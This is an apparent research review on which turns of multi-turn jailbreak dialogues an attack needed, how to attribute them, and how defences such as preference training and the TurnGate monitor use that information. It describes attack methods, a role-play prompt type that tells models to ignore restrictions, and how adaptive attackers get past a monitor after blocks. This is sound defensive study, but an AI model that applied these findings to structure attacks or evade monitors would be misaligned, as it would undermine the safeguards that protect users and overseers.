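| X-Teaming, two turns | 0.73 |
| TROJail, two turns | 0.68 |
| Both methods, three or more turns | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
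| X-Teaming, five turns, larger sample (111 attacks) | 0.51 |

A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.73 means that about 54% of the X-Teaming attacks needed only their last message, and 0.68 means that about 64% of the TROJail attacks did. In the larger sample of five-turn attacks, the average horizon was just over two and a half messages. The ratio was also lower in longer attacks that failed. Among those that peaked at a score of 4, the average ratio at the peak was 0.73 after two turns and 0.53 after five.

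### What each test can miss

Block removal can detect some kinds of dependence that single removal can't. If the harm survives without the first three messages, the attack didn't need any of them, even as a backup for another. Labeling each of the three "redundant" after single removals would not establish this.

But the effective horizon considers only how far back the needed messages go. If an attack needs the first and last of five messages and nothing in between, its horizon is 5 and its ratio is 1, although three messages are unnecessary. The order of the messages can also change the result when the logic stays the same. In the conversation that requires (A or B) and C, suppose that F is the final request and that the assistant's regenerated replies have no effect on the recipe:

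| Order of messages | Shortest sufficient run | Effective horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, F | B, C, F | 3 | 0.75 |
| C, A, B, F | C, A, B, F | 4 | 1 |

Single removal labels C critical and A and B redundant in both orders. In the first order, block removal shows that the outcome doesn't change without A as long as B is present. In the second, block removal doesn't show that either A or B could be removed, because the block would have to include C.

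The average ratio of about one half measures something different from the 47.1% of turns that He and colleagues found to be critical, though the two figures are similar. The horizon always includes the final message, so a horizon of 2.56 in a five-turn attack includes about 1.56 of the four earlier messages, or 39%. For the two-turn attacks, the corresponding figures are 46% and 36%.

If results did not vary by chance and removing more text never increased the harm, every critical turn would fall within the horizon, and the share of critical turns could not exceed these percentages. That share is 47.1%, which is higher than all three. The comparison is loose because the studies used different attacks and Wei and colleagues regenerate every reply. Chance could also explain some of the gap, because it affects the two tests in opposite ways.

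In single removal, an unlucky reply can make an irrelevant turn look critical. The search for the effective horizon is prone to the opposite error, because each shorter run of messages it tests is another chance for a lucky reply to make a needed message look unnecessary. Suppose that a five-turn attack succeeds reliably only with all five messages, and that each shorter run has a 20% chance of reaching the same score. The chance that at least one of the four shorter runs passes is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%. The average ratio of effective horizon to attack length would be 0.67, even though the attack needs all five messages to succeed reliably.

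Chance can also lengthen the horizon when a run that usually suffices happens to fail. The researchers suggest repeating the replays to get more robust estimates. If each run had to pass all three of three replays, the chance of a lucky pass in the example would fall from 59% to about 3%.

### Replaying an attack and discovering it

The replay reuses messages the attacker has already written. In the five-turn example, the attacker may have needed the first three turns to learn how the target model responds and work out what to ask next. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the removed messages as unnecessary for recovering the score, but say the attacker may still have needed them to discover the later ones.

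Leave-one-turn-out analysis has the same limit, because it keeps the final message fixed. To get past it, an analyst would have to let the attacker continue the shortened dialogue with new messages, as when measuring a total effect.

The distinction affects what a defender should conclude. Interrupting an attack at a turn outside the effective horizon could still stop an attacker who has not yet found the later messages. It would do nothing against someone who copies the finished messages and sends only the last two. A short horizon is therefore a reason to protect the end of a conversation, but not a reason to ignore the beginning. (The same paper also examines how far back training signals for a defence need to reach, which is a separate question.)

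### Removing pairs and groups

An analyst can look for dependence directly by removing two turns at once. If $c_{ij}$ is the fall in score when turns $i$ and $j$ are both missing, the interaction between them is

$$I_{ij} = c_{ij} - c_i - c_j.$$

The interaction between two turns is their joint fall minus the sum of their single credits, and it is zero if the turns act independently. The school and the allergy can substitute for each other, so each single credit is about 0, the joint fall is 0.86, and the interaction is about 0.86. The assistant needs the workplace and the teaching job together, so each single credit is 0.86, the joint fall is also 0.86, and the interaction is −0.86. The number of pairs of earlier turns grows from six in a five-turn dialogue to 171 in a 20-turn dialogue.

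Removing turns in pairs can't reveal every dependency. If any one of three turns is enough for the attack to succeed, removing two still leaves the third, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. Testing every larger group soon becomes impractical because the number of subsets grows so fast.

Removing all the redundant turns at once takes less compute because it adds only one version of the conversation to test. If the reply is still harmful, the critical turns and the final message were enough. If it becomes safe, some of the redundant turns could substitute for one another or each contributed a little. In the conversation with A, B and C, this test shows that the harmful reply depended on A or B being present. This version removes more text than a single-turn removal does, so its control should also remove more.

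To find out which of the redundant turns are needed, an analyst can borrow delta debugging, a method that programmers use to reduce a failing input to the part that triggers the failure. *DDOR* (2026) applies it to language models that refuse harmless requests, in order to isolate the part of a prompt that triggers the refusal. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies it to the worked examples in a prompt. For a jailbreak dialogue, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

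1. Split the earlier turns into two groups.
2. Test each group by itself with the final message. If the reply is still harmful, keep only that group and start again.
3. If neither group is enough, remove one group at a time from the dialogue. If the reply is still harmful, discard the removed group and continue with the rest.
4. If nothing can go, split the turns into smaller groups and repeat, until each group is a single turn.

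The result is "1-minimal", which means that removing any one of the remaining turns makes the reply safe. Every earlier turn in the shortened dialogue is therefore attack-critical. For A, B and C, the procedure might first separate A from B and C. B and C are enough, so it discards A and then can't discard anything else. If B had come before A, the procedure would have kept A and C. A's absence from the result therefore doesn't mean that A mattered less than B. To find substitutes, the analyst can remove B from the original dialogue and run the procedure again.

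Delta debugging works best when the outcome is monotone, as *SkillReducer* (2026) assumes. Here, that means adding a turn never makes a harmful reply safe, so turns that hinder an attack break the assumption. The conversation with "Ignore my last message" is already 1-minimal, because deleting any one of its three earlier turns changes the outcome. Yet the school message is enough by itself, so 1-minimality doesn't guarantee that no smaller set exists. Delta debugging would still find this smaller set, because it also tests small groups of turns by themselves.

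*VERSE* (2026) shows how far group removal can shorten a record, and why the analyst should check the outcome closely. It deals with software agents, whose records can be much longer than a jailbreak dialogue. One 103-step record failed 14 tests. A supervisor component proposed a subset of 8 steps and then one of 12, but in both replays only 5 of the 14 tests failed. The researchers rejected both subsets because they reproduced only part of the original failure. They accepted another 12-step subset, which failed exactly the same 14 tests.

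A shortened jailbreak dialogue might get the same harm score as the original, say 0.96, but contain a different harmful answer. An analyst should therefore compare the content of the two answers, as well as their scores, before concluding that the removed turns were unnecessary.

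## Explaining recorded attacks: comparison with other methods

An auditor reviewing a successful attack has a record of the conversation and wants to name the turns that explain its outcome. Leave-one-turn-out analysis can do this if the auditor can still run the target model. Several other methods also produce a list of turns, some of them from the log alone, but they don't all measure the same thing:

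| Method | What it needs besides the log | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-turn-out test | The target model and a judge | Whether the target model's answer changes without a turn |
| Classifier-based version | A safety classifier | Whether the classifier's score changes without a user message |
| Trained attribution model | The trained model | Whether a message resembles those that mattered in the training data |
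| Asking a language model | A language model | Which turns the model names |
| Gradients | The target model's weights | How strongly small changes to the input affect the probability of the recorded answer |
| Word list | A list of risky words | Which messages contain those words |
| Human annotators | Trained readers | Which messages a reader considers essential |

Subramanian and colleagues compared all of these except the one in the first row, using MTAG-Bench, their dataset of conversations labelled by replay.

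### How MTAG-Probe finds evidence

MTAG-Probe, their trained attribution model, has about 397 million parameters. It reads a finished conversation in three steps:

1. A text encoder converts each user message and each reply into a vector, one at a time.
2. A smaller network combines these vectors, so that the score of one message can depend on the rest of the conversation.
3. Separate outputs estimate whether the conversation is unsafe, which user messages contain evidence, and which words within them matter.

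The replies provide context, but only user messages can receive an evidence score.

The probe learned to identify evidence from replays in which replacing a message or passage had made the target model's replies safer. It therefore predicts the results of removal tests, so the auditor doesn't have to run them. It may also miss the messages those tests miss, because a message would not have been labeled positive if another part of the conversation could have had the same effect.

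The probe is also sensitive to wording. When the researchers paraphrased every user message and kept the replies, the probe's F1 score for finding the right messages fell from 61.9% to 46.9%. Some paraphrases may have changed which messages mattered, but the evidence labels stayed the same, so the test can't show how much of the drop came from the probe's own mistakes.

### The comparison with human annotators

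Two annotators read the 182 unsafe test conversations without seeing the probe's choices or the dataset's labels. They marked the user messages they considered essential to the unsafe outcome. The main comparison covers the 117 conversations that both annotators judged at least partly unsafe.

In each conversation, every method selected the same number of user messages. A selection counted as a hit if it included at least one message from each annotator's list, even if these were different messages.

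| Method | Hits | Jointly marked messages found | Selected messages that either annotator had marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 99.1% | 98.5% | 76.2% |
| Classifier-based leave-one-turn-out | 70.9% | 69.3% | 52.0% |
| Random choice | 34.8% | 30.4% | 29.4% |
| SurfaceRisk word list | 18.8% | 14.2% | 13.8% |

The middle column covers the 108 conversations in which the annotators had marked at least one message in common.

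MTAG-Probe scored a hit in 116 conversations and the classifier-based version in 83. In all 33 conversations where they differed, only MTAG-Probe scored a hit, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the hit rate is a lenient measure. Random choice found 30.9% of the messages that either annotator had marked, which implies that each method selected roughly three in ten user messages. By the stricter measure in the last column, about a quarter of the messages the probe selected were ones neither annotator had marked.

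### Why this doesn't test the original procedure

The version that scored 70.9% is the LOTO baseline described earlier, which masks one user message at a time and rescores the conversation with MTAG-Probe's own classifier. He and colleagues' test has the target model write a new answer, but this baseline doesn't, so the 70.9% doesn't show how well their procedure would have done.

The classifier-based version has a weakness here because the harmful reply stays in the text. In the bake-sale conversation, masking the mention of the school would leave the nut-free recipe in place, and a classifier could still recognise it. The score might barely change even if the assistant would never have written the recipe without that mention.

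The two procedures also treat the final message differently. The classifier-based version can select it, and so can the annotators, whereas He and colleagues always keep it. A second experiment shows how much this matters. The researchers deleted 15% of the user words in each of the 182 conversations, following each method's ranking, and had the probe's classifier read the result. These are the shares of conversations whose verdict changed from unsafe to safe:

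| Words deleted | From any user message | With the final request protected |
|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe's choices | 48.4% | 35.7% |
| Random passages in the messages MTAG-Probe chose | 44.0% | 35.7% |
| Choices of classifier-based leave-one-turn-out | 36.8% | 33.0% |
| Random words | 11.2% | 11.0% |

In the unrestricted test, the probe's choices changed 21 more verdicts than the classifier-based version's. With the final request protected, which is closer to He and colleagues' set-up, the difference was only five. In that second test, random passages from the probe's chosen messages did as well as its chosen words. Finding the right earlier messages apparently mattered more than choosing words within them, and masking messages one at a time found the right ones almost as well.

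The final request seems to matter mainly in combination with earlier messages. Deleting words only from this request changed 2.2% of verdicts, but protecting it reduced the probe's figure by 12.7 points. Single removals can miss this dependence, which may explain part of the probe's advantage.

The result also depends on the classifier. The researchers tried six designs for MTAG-Probe on separate development data. The designs ranged from 5.1 points worse than leave-one-turn-out at changing verdicts to 7.8 points better. The researchers chose the one with the 7.8-point advantage, and they considered this kind of result when choosing.

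Two other experiments tested the probe's choices on other models. Deleting the 15% of words that the probe chose in conversations from an outside dataset changed 50.6% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts and 28.7% of ShieldGemma's, while deleting words at random changed 17.7% and 15.2%. In the replays described earlier, deleting the probe's choices also made most of the target models' harmful final replies safe. Neither experiment included leave-one-turn-out, so nobody has yet compared the probe with a version of that method in which the target model answers again.

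### Does "essential" mean necessary?

The annotators decided what was essential by reading, but whether a message was necessary depends on what the target model would have done without it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its result. An explanation can have one property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights match those of human annotators. By that standard, the 99.1% is evidence that the probe's explanations are plausible.

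In text classification, *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* examined human-marked evidence in six datasets and found that it did not necessarily do well on tests of sufficiency and necessity. Results for the same marked text varied greatly between models, as one would expect if necessity depends on both the text and the model.

In the bake-sale conversation, annotators would probably mark the mention of the school as essential. They would be wrong if this assistant always makes baklava with sunflower seeds, and only a removal test would reveal the error. But if the user mentions both the school and a child's nut allergy, the annotators might mark both, while removing one at a time would make both look redundant. In that case the annotators would have the better explanation. So a disagreement between human labels and leave-one-turn-out doesn't show which one is mistaken.

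Human readers are still the natural standard for whether an outcome was harmful and whether an explanation makes sense to the people who have to act on it. The replays are better evidence than the annotations of whether an attack needed a message, because they show how the target model responded without it. A useful next step would be to delete the messages the annotators marked and replay those conversations too.

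### Asking a language model to name the turns

The simplest method is to give a language model the conversation and ask which turns explain the outcome. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with the target models that had produced the unsafe replies and with separate safety judges. The comparison covers 250 conversations for which both gave usable answers, 100 with annotated evidence and 150 without. The last row of the table comes from a separate set of 587 harmless conversations written to resemble unsafe ones.

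| Measure | MTAG-Probe | Target model | Safety judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice was annotated evidence | 85.0% | 59.0% | 83.0% |
| F1 score for finding the right messages | 63.6% | 35.6% | 39.5% |
| Named evidence where none was annotated | 28.7% | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| Named evidence in harmless lookalikes | 42.2% | 93.9% | 81.6% |

The judge's top choice was nearly as good as the probe's, but the judge rarely reported that there was nothing to find, so it is a poor tool for screening conversations. An auditor who already knows that an attack succeeded could still use the judge's top choice to decide which turn to test first.

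The 94.7% and 99.3% figures may slightly overstate the problem. The conversations without annotated evidence probably include some unsafe ones in which no single replacement passed the researchers' test, and a model that named a turn in one of these could have been right. This caveat doesn't apply to the harmless lookalikes, where the language models still named evidence in more than four-fifths of cases.

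*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that a model may give a coherent reason for a choice without having identified what led to it. Asking the target model about its own reply doesn't avoid this problem, and the target models did worse than the judges in this comparison.

The models in this test were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Stronger models have been tested on a related task, in which a language model reads the log of a failed task that several AI agents had worked on, and names the agent and the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced this task with a benchmark called Who&When. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models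 named the right step in 43% to 52% of short logs, which averaged 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of long ones, which averaged 29. This is far better than guessing but too unreliable for an audit. The percentages for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably included only 28 long logs, which is too few to rank the models.

Zheng and colleagues also found that models' activations can contain information that their answers leave out. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of small open models to pick out the failing step. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier was right on 47.6% of short logs, while the best of three ways of asking the model was right on 14.3%. If jailbreak conversations are similar to these logs, training a model to locate evidence may work better than improving the question, at least for small models.

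### Gradients and word lists

Gradient methods use the target model's weights to estimate how each part of the input affected the recorded answer. Let $L$ be the average log-probability of the tokens in the first unsafe reply, and let $e_i$ be the vector that represents input token $i$. The simpler method, Grad×Input, gives the token the score

$$g_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}.$$

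Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a path from an all-zero input to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = e_i \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L(\alpha e)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Subramanian and colleagues applied Grad×Input and Integrated Gradients to the user messages before the unsafe reply, using 32 steps to approximate the integral in Integrated Gradients. The top-ranked message was annotated as evidence in 71.6% of conversations for Grad×Input and 49.5% for Integrated Gradients, compared with 83.5% for MTAG-Probe. Within messages, both gradient methods ranked the text little better than a random ranking would have. Random ranking would have had an average precision of about 82.4%, because most of the scored text was evidence. Integrated Gradients reached 82.5%, Grad×Input 85.0% and the probe 98.8%.

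A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. If the school and the allergy are each enough to keep nuts out of the baklava, slightly weakening either may have almost no effect, so both can get low scores. Gradients also share AttriBoT's problem of explaining the recorded wording instead of its harmfulness.

More detailed studies of models' internals have not yet covered whole dialogues. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) traces how jailbreaks pass through the early layers of one model, Llama-2-7B-chat, but analyses only single passes through the network. Its data contain four successful attacks, and switching off individual internal features failed as an intervention in all four.

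Word lists don't need model weights or a second model, but they can't reliably separate harmful conversations from harmless ones on the same topic. SurfaceRisk, a list of 181 entries, flagged 59.3% of unsafe conversations and 50.0% of harmless ones at its most sensitive setting. At its strictest, it flagged only 18.1% of unsafe conversations and 4.9% of harmless ones. Most of the words that mattered were not on the list. MTAG-Probe changed 46.2% of its classifier's verdicts when it could delete only unlisted words, compared with 48.4% when it could delete any word.

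### Support turns in a forecasting system

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, used a language model to label turns for a different purpose. Their system, Recast, predicts whether a conversation will become unsafe within the next few turns. To train it, they needed harmless conversations that closely resembled harmful ones, and they made them in three steps:

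1. A language model reads a harmful conversation and names its "support turns", the earlier turns whose information the final harmful turn reuses or combines.
2. Another language model rewrites the conversation towards a safe goal, mainly by changing the support turns and the turn where the harm occurs.
3. A safety evaluator checks that the new version is harmless.

None of these steps tests whether the harm depended on a particular support turn. The last check can't show this because the rewriting also changes the harmful turn. This may not matter much for making training data, since the rewritten conversation only has to be harmless and similar to the original. An auditor should treat support turns as candidates for a removal test.

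Lin and colleagues did remove turns in one case study, a conversation about vehicle security that eventually became harmful. After the fifth turn, Recast estimated an 85.0% risk of harm within three turns. The researchers removed each of the four earlier turns and had Recast estimate the risk again:

| Turn removed | New risk estimate | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.725 |
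| 3 | 0.004 | 0.846 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.622 |

The falls add up to 2.32, nearly three times the original estimate, so the forecast depended on several turns in combination. Removing the second, third or fourth turn alone would have cancelled the warning, which requires an estimate above 0.5. As with MTAG-Probe's classifier, these results show what the forecast depended on, which may differ from what was needed to make the target model comply.

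### Differences between target models

He and colleagues conclude that a turn's contribution is specific to the target, for two reasons. First, the wording of successful attacks differed between targets at the end of the dialogue as well as at the start. By the fifth turn, a safety classifier rated 80% of the user messages sent to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as unsafe, compared with 47% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 46% for gpt-oss-20b. Second, attacks on the Qwen model could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

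Both patterns describe what successful attacks on each model looked like. They don't come from the removal test, so a feature that most successful attacks share may still be unnecessary. The researchers also trained a separate attacker against each target, so some of the contrast may reflect differences between the attackers. Researchers have also used turn credit to train stronger attackers, which makes the method dual-use.

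*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* found that the same attack method had very different success rates against different target models. X-Teaming succeeded on 80.5% of requests to Llama-3.3-70B but only 13.8% of requests to GPT-5.6 Luna. ActorBreaker did best against Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 37.1%, so the ranking of the targets depends on the attack. But the researchers measured the effective horizon on only one target for each attack method, so those results can't show whether an attack needs more of the earlier conversation against some models than others.

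A direct test would send the same user messages to two target models, keep the dialogues in which both gave a harmful final answer, and remove the same turns from each. With matched controls, a turn that was critical for one model and redundant for the other would be evidence of a real difference between them. The sample would leave out attacks that work on only one model, where the differences may be greatest.

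## Using critical turns to train defences

A defender who knows which turns an attack needed can train the target model to answer them differently. He et al. find those turns with the leave-one-turn-out test, then train the model to give a more limited answer where its original reply was harmless and to refuse where that reply was harmful. They aim to interrupt an attack's preparation without teaching the model to refuse ordinary questions.

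### From critical turns to training examples

They built the training data in four steps:

1. They ran their trained attacker on 5,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. This produced 4,464 successful dialogues.
2. They applied the leave-one-turn-out test to these dialogues and found 2,528 attack-critical turns.
3. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, checked the target model's own reply at each critical turn. If the reply was harmless and wasn't a refusal, they called the turn a latent-risk turn. If it was harmful, they called it a direct-harm turn, and they put the final turn of every successful attack in the same group. They discarded safe refusals, which needed no correction.
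4. A language model wrote a better reply for each remaining turn.

The result was 2,248 latent-risk examples and 4,777 direct-harm examples. Final turns should account for 4,464 of the direct-harm examples, leaving 313 from earlier turns. But only 280 critical turns remain after subtracting the latent-risk turns, so the published counts don't quite match.

Qwen3Guard may flag an earlier reply as harmful even though the HarmBench classifier scored it below 0.9. The dialogues stop at the first reply whose HarmBench score reaches that threshold.

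At least 1,936 of the successful attacks, or 43%, had no critical turn, because 2,528 critical turns can come from at most 2,528 dialogues. These attacks contributed only their final turn. Some were probably very short. In others, either of two earlier turns may have been enough, so removing just one did not stop the attack. The defence gets no latent-risk examples from such pairs, even if the attack needed one of the two.

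The new reply to a latent-risk turn still answers the question, but it leaves out details that would make later misuse easier and says what the information is appropriate for. For example, if a user asks how banks check a caller's identity, the original reply might describe every check in detail, while the new one might explain the checks from the customer's side and give advice on recognising a fraudulent call. The new reply to a direct-harm turn refuses, briefly explains the risk and, where possible, offers a safe alternative.

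### Training on pairs of replies

Each example now has three parts: the conversation up to that point, $c$; the new reply, $y^+$, which the model should prefer; and the original reply, $y^-$, which it should avoid. He and colleagues train on these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. For one example, the loss that training tries to reduce is

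$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^+) - g(y^-)\,]\big), \quad\text{where}\quad g(y) = \log \pi_\psi(y\mid c) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c).$$

Here $\pi_\psi$ is the probability of a reply under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before training, so $g(y)$ is positive if training has made the reply more probable. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss.

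At the start, the two models are the same, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket is then $\log 4$, $\sigma$ is 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies change relative to each other, so it also falls if both become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will write anything like the preferred reply.

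### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way and attacked it with three methods: their own trained attacker and two earlier multi-turn attacks, ActorAttack and MUSE-A. They compared it with two existing defences. SafeMT, from the creators of ActorAttack, trains the model to refuse at the first turn where it would start producing harmful content, and mixes in ordinary helpful conversations. MUSE-D, from the creators of MUSE-A, also uses preference pairs, but it finds risky earlier turns through a search and often rewrites them as refusals. The table gives attack success rates:

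| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | He and colleagues' attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.17% | 51.57% | 87.84% |
| SafeMT | 3.14% | 9.43% | 28.30% |
| MUSE-D | 30.81% | 6.28% | 50.94% |
| Direct-harm examples only | 17.61% | 1.26% | 10.06% |
| Direct-harm and latent-risk examples | 15.72% | 1.89% | 9.43% |

The figures for the untrained model are somewhat uncertain. The paper reports an average of 58.63%, but these three columns average 62.19%. It also reports ActorAttack's success rate on this model as 47.17% in one place and 34.59% in another. The full defence greatly reduces attack success whichever figures are right.

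The comparison with the other defences is less clear, because a defence has an advantage against the attack that supplied its training data. SafeMT has the lowest rate against ActorAttack, and the new defence has the lowest against He and colleagues' attacker. MUSE-D does far better against MUSE-A than against the other two attacks, although it doesn't have the lowest rate there. He and colleagues don't report retraining their attacker against the defended model, which would be a harder test.

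Training on multi-turn attacks doesn't always help against single messages. On WildGuardTest, a set of human-labelled harmful prompts, SafeMT raised the success rate of disguised requests from 36.39% to 41.84%. The full defence reduced it to 7.72%. On a set of role-play jailbreaks that tell the model to ignore its restrictions, success fell from 32.33% to 8.33%.

### What the latent-risk examples added

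Most of the improvement came from direct-harm examples, nearly all of them final turns. A defender can find those without a leave-one-turn-out test. Adding the latent-risk examples lowered the average success rate of the three attacks only slightly, from 9.64% to 9.01% (last two rows of the table).

The percentages match a test of 159 requests per attack, the number of HarmBench requests that He and colleagues use elsewhere. That gives these numbers of successful attacks:

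| Attack | Without latent-risk examples | With latent-risk examples |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 28 | 25 |
| MUSE-A | 2 | 3 |
| He and colleagues' attacker | 16 | 15 |
| Total, out of 477 | 46 | 43 |

Three fewer successes out of 477 could easily be chance. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.1. He and colleagues write that latent-risk turns further reduce attack success, but these results are equally compatible with no effect. The falls on the two single-message tests were about 0.3 points each, or roughly one prompt in 300.

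Even a larger improvement wouldn't show that the leave-one-turn-out test had identified the right turns, because adding the latent-risk examples also increased the training set from 4,777 to 7,025 examples and introduced a new style of reply. A better comparison would be to replace the latent-risk examples with 2,248 redundant turns rewritten in the same way. If that defence worked just as well, the choice of turns wouldn't matter.

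The effect on general ability is also uncertain. He and colleagues report an improvement on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy was 0.342 before training, 0.320 after training without latent-risk examples, and 0.356 after training with them. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers used the main set of 448 questions or the harder Diamond subset of 198. The rise from 0.320 to 0.356 is about 16 questions on the main set or 7 on Diamond. The 95% margin of error for that difference is about 6 percentage points on the main set and 9 on Diamond, so a rise of 3.6 points is weak evidence of improvement. Comparing the models' answers question by question could be more precise.

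On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 0.865 before training, 0.835 after training without latent-risk examples and 0.845 after training with them. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were between 0.733 and 0.736 for every version.

He and colleagues conclude that the defence avoids unnecessary refusals, but their results on exam questions don't measure that directly. The argument for narrowing an answer instead of refusing is that someone with an ordinary reason for asking still gets help. To test this, they would have needed harmless conversations on sensitive subjects and a measure of how useful the new replies were.

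### From hindsight to a live conversation

The leave-one-turn-out test starts from a finished attack, with a final message and a known harmful request. A defence running at the second turn of a live conversation has neither the final message nor a statement of what the user wants.

The preferred replies in the training data also rely on hindsight. For each latent-risk turn, the model that wrote the new reply received the attacker's harmful request along with the conversation so far, so it could guard against that kind of misuse. The trained model has to produce a similar reply from the conversation alone.

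Shen and colleagues point out that an attacker and a user with no harmful aim can send the same series of innocent-looking turns. If their conversations are identical up to that point, a defence based only on the conversation can't tell the two users apart and has to treat them the same way.

Innocent conversations containing a given message can far outnumber attacks containing it. Suppose a message appears in 100,000 conversations, 50 of which are attacks. A defence that reacts to it every time will affect 99,950 innocent conversations. This may be acceptable if the reaction is a slightly narrower answer, but probably not if it is a refusal. He and colleagues' milder treatment of latent-risk turns therefore makes sense, even though the benefit in their experiment was too small to detect.

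However, all of their preference examples come from successful attacks. None shows a harmless conversation in which the fuller answer was better, so the model may learn to narrow its answers more often than necessary. *TRACE* (2026), a separate defence with the same name as He and colleagues' method, includes such cases by training on both attacks and harmless conversations, some on subjects close to harmful ones. It also splits every conversation into one example per turn, each ending at the current user message, so the model trains only on the context available at that turn.

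The test removes both the user's message and the target model's reply, but training the model can change only its reply. In the bake-sale conversation, the user's mention of the school stays in the context however the assistant responds, so it can still influence the later recipe. A critical turn is therefore a good place to intervene only if the outcome depended at least partly on the reply. An analyst could check this by putting the rewritten reply into the recorded dialogue, leaving the user's message in place, and generating the final answer again. He and colleagues don't report this check.

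### TurnGate and the first harm-enabling turn

Shen and colleagues leave the target model unchanged and add a monitor, TurnGate. At each turn, the monitor reads the conversation so far, the new user message and the reply the target model is about to send. It then passes the reply or blocks it, and a block ends the conversation.

The monitor should block at the first harm-enabling turn. Let $h_{t-1}$ be the conversation before turn $t$, $x_t$ the new user message and $\tilde y_t$ the reply awaiting delivery. Let $\mathrm{Suff}$ equal 1 if all this information together would be enough for a capable person to carry out the harmful aim $x_0$, and 0 otherwise. The first harm-enabling turn is

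$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(h_{t-1}, x_t, \tilde y_t, x_0) = 1\},$$

or infinity if the conversation never reaches that point. Two conversations with the same user messages can have different values of $t^*$, because one target model may give only general guidance where another gives usable details.

This differs from an attack-critical turn. In Shen and colleagues' data, every harmful dialogue ends at $t^*$, so TurnGate looks for the final turn, which leave-one-turn-out analysis always keeps. All earlier turns count as turns to let through, even if the attack depended on them. At a latent-risk turn, He and colleagues would narrow the reply, while an ideal TurnGate would let the original reply through and wait.

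To train the monitor, Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset from 400 harmful and 400 harmless aims in chemistry and cybersecurity. For each harmful aim, an automated attacker tried different lines of questioning and changed its approach when the target model's replies were unhelpful. An evaluator marked the turn at which the accumulated information became sufficient for the aim. The harmless dialogues use similar technical vocabulary so that the monitor can't rely on alarming words. The dataset has 20 dialogues per aim, which makes 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues.

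The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on the correct decision at each turn. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own decisions. The table compares the result with some of the alternatives they tested, using dialogues about aims that had not appeared in training:

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Harmful: blocked at $t^*$ | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
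|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only user messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on labels for whole dialogues | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on labels for each turn | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate (the same, with reinforcement learning) | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

The model trained on whole dialogues rarely missed an attack, but it blocked 39.1% of harmless conversations and usually blocked harmful ones too early. Training on labels for each turn gave a better balance. Reinforcement learning then cut the share of missed attacks by 20.2 percentage points. Most of that reduction came from early blocks, which rose by 13.1 points, while blocks at the right turn rose by 7.1 points.

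TurnGate's main score gives partial credit for early blocks. *TurnGate*, a short online summary of the work (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives an example in which the fourth turn is the harm-enabling one. Blocking there scores 1, blocking at the second turn scores 2/4, and missing the attack scores 0. TurnGate averages 0.602 on harmful dialogues. Blocks at exactly the harm-enabling turn contribute 0.414 of that, so early blocks scored about 0.46 each on average and typically came a little under halfway to that turn. The overall F1 score, 0.699, combines the 0.602 with the 0.834 for harmless dialogues.

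An attacker who can respond to blocks is harder to stop. In live tests, Shen and colleagues let the attacker go back and try another route after a refusal. The attacker succeeded on 26% of aims after one round of attempts and on just under 68% after five. TurnGate also did less well on subjects outside its training. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. The share of missed attacks therefore more than doubled, although the paper calls the overall loss of performance moderate.

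### How far back the training signal has to reach

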